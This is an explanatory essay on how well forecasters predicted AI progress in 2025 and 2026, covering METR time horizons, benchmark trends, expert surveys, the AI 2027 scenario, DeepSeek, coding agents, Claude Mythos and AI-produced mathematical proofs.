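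The points on this scale have no everyday meaning, but a forecaster can extrapolate them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. At that rate, the best score would reach 169 in November 2026. Globaia now lists a best score of 174. If the scale has stayed the same, models made progress in less than 13 months that would have taken at least 16 months at the old rate.

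### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses an intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt the tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

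A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A more capable model has a larger α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

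OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in August 2025 in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%. On this curve, GPT-5 has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

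These percentages are averages over tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns against reading the horizon as the time an AI can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people do. It also compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't already know the project could do in two hours.

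### When the trend steepened

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with 131 days for those released since 2023 and seven months over the long run.

The faster trend had begun well before then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 on Epoch's own index, where the yearly gain rose from about 8 points to 15, and to October 2024 on METR's measure. Between those dates, in September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct solutions to problems a computer can check.

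Observers took more than a year to agree that the trend had changed. METR mentioned the possibility in March 2025, but had evidence from only a few models. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was probably faster than before, but not by much. In November, METR still judged a new OpenAI model to be on trend. The January 2026 revision was the first estimate since the change to use a larger set of long tasks.

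The delay is understandable because the two trends differ by only a factor of about two after one year. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in that time, and one that doubles every 131 days grows 6.9-fold. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, also about a factor of two in each direction. One new model a year after the change therefore could not have settled which trend was right.

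Part of the apparent speed-up may come from measuring difficulty by how long tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of this range between May 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes. But the horizon kept growing quickly well beyond that range, doubling about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

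Some people expected the fast period to be short. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. By November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

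### A forecast in hours

A forecaster at the start of 2026 could take Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours and project it one year ahead using each of METR's doubling times.

| Doubling time | Models used to estimate it | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 18 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 34 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 86 hours |

On 14 January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a very similar forecast. She started from the long-run trend, which gave a little under 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and METR had estimated its horizon at about 12 hours.

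That estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra didn't take the number literally. METR had too few long tasks to measure such a model well, and had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more. By May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Every forecast in the table is above that limit, so the old task set can't show which doubling time was best.

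### Why 2% to 4% is a large step

Benchmark scores can't rise above 100%, so they need a different kind of trend line. Todd (2026) admits in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%.

A model whose score rises from 2% to 4% solves twice as many problems as before. Ratios of scores don't work as well for high scores, since a score of 60% can't double. Odds can be used instead, because they can keep doubling however high the score is. A score of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and a score of 50% is odds of 1 to 1.

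| Times the odds have doubled | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 9 | 91% |

If each doubling takes three months, someone who expected the first rise to repeat, in percentage points, every three months would predict a score of about 19% after 27 months, but the actual score would be 91%.

METR's formula gives a reason to expect a pattern like this. If a model's ability, α, grows steadily, its log-odds of success on any given task grow steadily too. This holds only approximately for a whole benchmark, because it mixes easy and hard problems. Equal steps on this scale also may not be equal gains in ability. *General capability* makes that objection to every scale in use, including Epoch's index.

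FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers, illustrates the method. The best score rose from 2% in late November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, so the odds grew about 34-fold in roughly a year. The same growth again would give 96% at the end of 2026. But OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24% in December 2024. From then to the end of 2025, the odds only slightly more than doubled, and the same growth again would give 60%. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

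The steeper line was therefore nearly right, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance. Although the two lines start only weeks apart, their endpoints differ by 36 points. Both were still more accurate than Todd's own forecast, made in August 2025, of 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most people who answered the same question.

### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, began a yearly forecasting survey in 2024. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the results of the first, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

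The table uses results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and adds the growth in odds. For SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, it starts from the scores o3 reached while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Score at end of 2025 | Forecast growth in odds | Actual growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold |
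| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 4.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
| Cybench | Hacking-contest problems | 35% | 62% | 82% | 3.0-fold | 8.5-fold |

On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some respondents doubted that companies would publish high scores on Cybench, because doing so might attract scrutiny. Others judged the problems to be hard and did not extend the trend.

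The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions are very little evidence.

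The revenue forecast was further off. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (the latest month's sales projected over a year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, when the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains almost half of the miss on a ratio scale. The rest came from revenue growing faster than they expected, by nearly fivefold.

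By contrast, forecasters who followed AI closely overestimated how quickly public concern would grow. In 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. This is a demanding measure, because a person can worry about AI and still name inflation or immigration first.

### The expert panel and Todd's scores

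The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in the summer of 2025. About once a month, it asks AI scientists, people in industry and policy researchers for forecasts, and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the experts' forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or greatly helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Todd's review credits AI with a solution in September 2026.

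Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel, published his review of the panel's forecasts and his own in October 2026.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most of the panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
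| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Every result in the table was higher or earlier than the forecast, but the errors vary widely in size. Todd's FrontierMath forecast put the odds at about a thirtieth of what they turned out to be. The superforecasters' revenue forecast was low by perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars, and revenue passed it at least five months early. Todd's forecast that the 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 still looked about right in October. His median revenue forecast for the leading AI companies, $225 billion, may even have been too high.

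Todd attributes most of his errors to the steepening trend. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast about halfway between the old rate and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but the faster growth continued and his forecasts were too low. By the end of 2025 he had switched to the faster trend and was comparing low scores by ratio, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

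He and most other forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on national output (GDP) or employment by late 2026. This was a safe forecast, close to predicting no change, but people who expected rapid progress in AI could easily have got it wrong. AI can improve rapidly and still have little effect on the economy. If it helps with 5.7% of work tasks and saves a fifth of the time on each, it saves only about 1% of all working time.

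In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Some of what the panel reported is hard to score. For one question, members predicted how votes would divide among different scenarios, but the panel's first report presented their answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. The Institute changed the wording after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

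### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 a small group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research, and progress then speeds up sharply. The group presented the story as the single most likely course of events. Their median dates were later, so somewhat slower progress would not have surprised them.

After four months the scenario looked too fast. One commenter in tdo's forum thread noted that it required 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%. Models did not reach 85% by the end of the year either. Another commenter compared GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes with a curve in the scenario that reached four hours by the end of 2025, and considered the gap strong evidence against the scenario.

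A year later the scenario looked much more accurate. Todd cites an estimate that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described, which puts them two to five months behind after a year and a half. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company making $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's annual revenue was about $65 billion.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up research more than it did at that point in the scenario, which was the comparison that mattered most to them. METR had guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. If so, AI was speeding up research by an amount that the scenario did not reach until five months later. All of them now expect AI researchers better than any human in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. However,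 METR's estimate of the total speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the five-month lead would probably disappear.

### Running out of test, and training for it

Benchmarks become less informative as models get good at them. FrontierMath provides little further information about models that score 94%, and METR had almost no tasks hard enough for the models of 2026. The title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

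Most of these problems seem to have little effect on the slope of METR's trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

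Developers also train their models on work that resembles the tests. According to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where most of 2025's progress took place. Training on hacking contests and machine-learning code could raise a model's success on those 14 without making it much better at other long jobs. A forecast of the score may still be accurate, since developers will probably keep training for the same tests. The problem matters more to someone who uses the score to predict what AI will do in an office or a laboratory.

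Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the speed-up of 2024 may apply mainly to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Similarly, METR's November update found continued exponential growth on some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful.

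Naam (2026) makes this objection most forcefully, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models do real work inside the companies. From these data, Naam estimates time horizons, at an 80% success rate, of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data for the same models at the same success rate were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

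METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a large gap is not surprising in itself. An 80% standard is also hard to meet on everyday requests. If a quarter of the short ones are too vague or badly posed for anyone to complete, a model can't reach 80% at any length. Naam's point about growth is harder to dismiss. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. But four months at one company is a short record, and the AI companies' sales suggest that customers found the models useful sooner than forecasters had expected.

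### One fast period

Nearly all of these forecasts cover 2025 and 2026, when progress was unusually fast. In such a period, forecasters who expect the most progress tend to look best, just as the most pessimistic ones do in a recession. The results are also correlated, as they were in the 2022 tournament.

The 2025 survey gives some evidence that expecting fast progress was not enough to forecast well. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though chance could explain the difference. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, the FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was 65.7%, which was 25 points too high, but only 15 people had answered that question. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, but she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had still been somewhat too optimistic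 about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

The verdict on a forecast also depends on when someone reviews it. In August 2025, GPT-5 made *AI 2027* look too aggressive and the cautious forecasters look sensible. A review of the scenario written then would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the one Todd reached fourteen months later.

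## The surprises of 2025 and 2026: DeepSeek, coding agents, Mythos and mathematics

Forecasters predicted several benchmark scores for 2025 quite well, but four events in 2025 and 2026 surprised many people. In January 2025, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked investors. That November, coding agents became reliable enough for daily use, though few programmers noticed until the new year. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release. Between September and November 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that most forecasters had expected to stay open for years or decades.

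### DeepSeek and the market fall of January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students, R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download the model or use it for free in an app.

A month earlier, in December, DeepSeek had published the figure that alarmed investors. It reported that the final training run of V3, the language model underlying R1, took 2.8 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That was a tiny sum beside what American companies were spending on data centres, but it excluded staff, earlier experiments and the price of buying the chips.

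The cost was close to trend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that the cost of training a model to a given level had been falling by a factor of about four each year, and that one of Anthropic's 2024 models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At that rate, a model that cost $30 million would cost $7.5 million a year later. The trend he described was not new, though he had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor. R1's abilities came somewhat early. Epoch AI had estimated in November 2024 that the best downloadable models trailed the best private ones by 5 to 22 months, and R1 caught up with o1 about four months after OpenAI released o1's first version.

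On 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17% that day, and its market value dropped by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors apparently feared that cheaper training would reduce chip sales, although training had been getting cheaper for years while chip sales soared. The shares regained about 9% the next day, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

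People who followed the field had seen a preview of R1 in November and V3 in December, so the model itself should not have surprised them much. But they could not have predicted the day investors would react from trends in costs or test scores.

### Coding agents in November 2025

A coding agent lets a language model read a programmer's files, change them, run the program and try again after an error. Anthropic released one, Claude Code, in February 2025. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls that he did not use it every day at first because he had to correct it too often. On 24 November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which got most of his everyday problems right. OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 models brought a similar improvement to its own agent, Codex.

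Benchmark scores had shown no sign of a leap. METR judged one of OpenAI's November models to be on trend. Epoch AI reported that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, ended the year below the median forecast. The best model at the end of the year failed 19% of the test's problems, down from 28% at the start.

A modest fall in failures can still change whether an agent is worth using. Suppose a task takes *h* minutes by hand, instructing the agent and checking its work takes *c* minutes, and a failure costs a further *f* minutes to find and repair. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average time saved is

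$$S = h - c - (1 - p)f$$

The table assumes an hour by hand, 20 minutes of instructing and checking, and two hours for each failure.

| Agent's success rate | Average time saved per task |
|---|---|
| 50% | −20 minutes |
| 60% | −8 minutes |
| 70% | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 28 minutes |

Every ten-point improvement in the agent's success rate adds the same 12 minutes, but the rise from 60% to 70% is the one that leads a sensible programmer to hand over the task instead of working by hand. To predict when that switch would happen, a forecaster would have needed to know *c* and *f* as well as *p*. The benchmarks measured only *p*, and *c* and *f* differ between programmers and between tasks.

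Programmers recognised the change afterwards. On 4 January, six weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, Willison (2026) described the change as a moment when small improvements carry a model across "an invisible capability line". *November Inflection* (2026), published in May on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 but "wasn't aware of it at the time". Both texts name GPT-5.2 as the other important model of that November, though OpenAI released it in December.

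The holidays gave programmers who had been too busy to experiment at work a couple of weeks to try the new models, and by January many of them were excited, as Willison recalled in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026). They might have taken longer to notice the change if Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in February. Willison found such changes hard to judge even with practice. In November 2026 he still couldn't decide whether Claude Fable 5.2, which he had been using for weeks, was another turning point or just a further improvement.

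These are the impressions of enthusiastic users, who can be wrong. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. But Willison and Tornhill describe a change in what they did all day, which is harder to misjudge than time saved.

The public had less opportunity to notice. Coding agents are useful mainly to people who have code to change, and a programmer can often check the result in seconds by running it. Most other people used these models as chatbots, and the answers in December were only slightly better than the good ones they got in October. Some casual tests would even have misled them. Willison likes to ask new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and both of the November models drew broken bicycles. By early January, he and two other programmers were already using the name "Deep Blue" for the listlessness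 that some software engineers felt when AI could do their work.

### Claude Mythos in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. According to Willison, the company considered it too dangerous to release because it could work out how to exploit security flaws as well as find them.

The best score on the hacking benchmark Cybench had already beaten the forecasts for 2025 by a wide margin, so strong hacking skills alone were not a surprise. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos and concluded that its ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

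A seven-month lead is far short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump, but it can still be a large gain when the trend is fast. If hacking ability doubled every 131 days, as METR's time horizon had done since 2023, seven months would equal 1.6 doublings, or roughly a threefold improvement. A company that had planned its security work around the old trend would also have seven months less to finish it.

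Anthropic chose when and how to announce Mythos, and could have said nothing or waited until it had a public version. People had noticed ChatGPT because anyone could try it, but hardly anyone could try Mythos, so the news relied on what Anthropic and its partners said about the model. Anthropic benefits commercially when people believe its models are powerful. OpenAI had drawn attention in a similar way in 2019 by holding back the full version of GPT-2, a far weaker model. Epoch AI's findings suggest that the warning about Mythos was better founded than the one about GPT-2, at least for exploiting flaws.

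In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Willison describes as Mythos with its security skills blocked. Three days later the US government placed it under export controls that amounted to a ban, and users regained access on 1 July. By comparison, the first government action against ChatGPT came about four months after its launch.

### Mathematics from May to November 2026

In August 2025, a month after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) still called the resolution of major conjectures "a distant prospect", but it happened a little over a year later.

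| Announced in 2026 | By | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 6 October | OpenAI | 372 results on open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) judges that the AI proof would have deserved publication in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reports that by August, AI systems had settled several questions from the 1960s, including the Lindenstrauss retraction problem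 of 1964. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes a test that month with ten research problems. At least one system produced an essentially correct solution to seven of them, for tens to hundreds of dollars each.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each solution. Mathematicians had since solved only one of them. OpenAI's system proved that the speed can grow without limit by constructing a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti.

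According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It had been training a much stronger model for four days, and it set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. About a hundred of the agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had around 10,000 agents at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

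The rumour about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was wrong. They had solved a different problem, about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI might well have tried Navier–Stokes within a few months anyway, but the mistaken rumour led it to try when it did. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November.

For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) explains that reports give different totals because the company sorted the 722 papers into 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The proofs came with complete Lean versions in 42% of cases. Each result cost very roughly $100 to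 $1,000 in computing.

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also highlights a proof that randomness gives no extra power to programs with very little memory, and a way of multiplying large whole numbers that is slightly faster than many had thought possible.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day, and several independent programs checked the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified on 21 November that both the statement and the proof are correct.

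### What forecasters had expected of mathematics

Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, AI researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize type. AI solved such a problem in 2026, about 28 years before that date. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the survey the largest of its kind at the time.

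Other forecasters missed by less. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put the question to 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025 (*Wave 2*, 2025). One of the superforecasters, Dan Mayland, explained his answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Metaculus users answered two similar questions, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) and *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024).

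| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers, median | About 2054 |
| Early 2025 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Perhaps a year and a half away |
| 2025 | Experts and superforecasters on the panel, medians | About 20% by 2030 |
| 2025 | Mayland | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 |
| 2025 | Todd | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 38% that AI solves the next one |
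| June 2026 | Metaculus | December 2035 |

Some of these numbers are low because of how strictly "solved" was defined. The panel counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute recognised the solution, which requires publication and then a wait of at least two years. Mayland noticed this and put his forecast for 2027 close to zero. He will almost certainly be right under that definition, although OpenAI solved the problem in 2026. Todd calls his 7% "woefully off", but if he was answering the same question, he may get a good score too. The later Metaculus question required an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

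Hassabis was the most accurate. His year and a half, counted from the beginning of 2025, ended in mid-2026, about two months before a rival company found the Navier–Stokes solution. Mayland gave Hassabis's remark more weight than anything else, but first had to decide whether it was serious or hype. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few others who foresaw this progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

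Few people expected a second solution soon after the first. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Prediction markets also put low odds on a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The superforecasters' estimate was reasonable, since only a few months remained and nobody outside Anthropic could see how far Alpöge had got. Even the date of his announcement depended on a constraint he had discussed with the company's leadership, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

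### Why rising scores did not warn them

FrontierMath scores rose faster than Todd had expected, but he thought solving hard problems with known answers might be quite different from finding something new. Experts on the LEAP panel had similar doubts, and Mayland thought the Millennium problems required deep thought over very long periods.

The forecasters were right that open problems are harder. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) takes the latest scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier to mean that AI can solve about 90% of well-defined research problems. On a separate list of 49 open problems, AI had solved only ten, five of them with human help. In OpenAI's October release, the success rate was about 9%. But the forecasters mistakenly assumed that a low success rate meant almost no chance of a famous result. A system that solves about 9% of 4,000 open problems produces 372 results, and some are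 likely to be important.

The list of 49 also suggests that mathematicians could not easily tell which problems would be hard for AI. AI solved 6 of the 22 problems that the list's compilers had rated moderately interesting, 2 of the 18 rated solid results, 1 of the 6 rated major advances and 1 of the 3 rated breakthroughs. The numbers are small, but the success rate did not fall steadily as importance rose.

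Repeated attempts probably widened the gap between scores and results. If a single attempt has probability *q* of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With *q* at 0.1%, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts succeed 63% of the time and 3,000 succeed 95% of the time. This works in mathematics because a computer can pick out the one correct proof from thousands of failures, which it can't do with 3,000 business plans. Agents running on one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so 10,000 of them are equivalent to far fewer than 10,000 independent attempts. Still, forecasters had to predict spending as well as skill, as they did with AlphaGo, because anyone who looked only at scores from single attempts would have underestimated what a company could do with a large budget and a proof checker.

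Forecasters also had no good trend to extrapolate. AI had solved no Millennium problems before September 2026, and people had solved one in 25 years. The First Proof benchmark, which uses unpublished problems from mathematicians' current work, is much closer to research. But as *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) notes, it had not run long enough to extrapolate from. Forecasters could see AI improving at mathematics, but unlike in chess, they had no rating for the level it had to reach.

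In May, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* included a bet that progress was not about to level off and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected. This happened within five months. The much larger groups surveyed a year or two earlier had mostly failed to foresee it, but an expert who had studied one striking proof could do so a few months ahead.

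### How much attention the four events drew

Of these surprises, DeepSeek came closest to ChatGPT. Appfigures, a firm that tracks apps, counted about 16 million downloads of DeepSeek's app in its first 18 days, whereas UBS had estimated 57 million users for ChatGPT's first month. The stock market reacted far more strongly than it had at any point in the months after ChatGPT's launch. Nvidia lost almost six times as much market value in a day as Google's parent company had lost after Bard's first mistake. But public concern about AI did not visibly change. In June 2025, Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% the previous August.

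The evidence on coding agents and Mythos comes mostly from programmers, security specialists and officials, so it can't show how many other people noticed.

Mathematicians reacted quickly to the results of 2026. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration that AI companies' race to solve problems was harming mathematics (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). By 9 October, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) had collected responses to the release of 6 October. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "was complete science fiction", and the full proof came six weeks later.

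General news outlets covered the results too, but gave readers less reason to care. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* pointed out that the problem had no clear practical value, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) focused on the dispute with Alpöge and Buckmaster. People also couldn't try out a proof themselves, as they had with ChatGPT. Even the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, told Aaronson that the paper proving it was impossible to read without help from AI.

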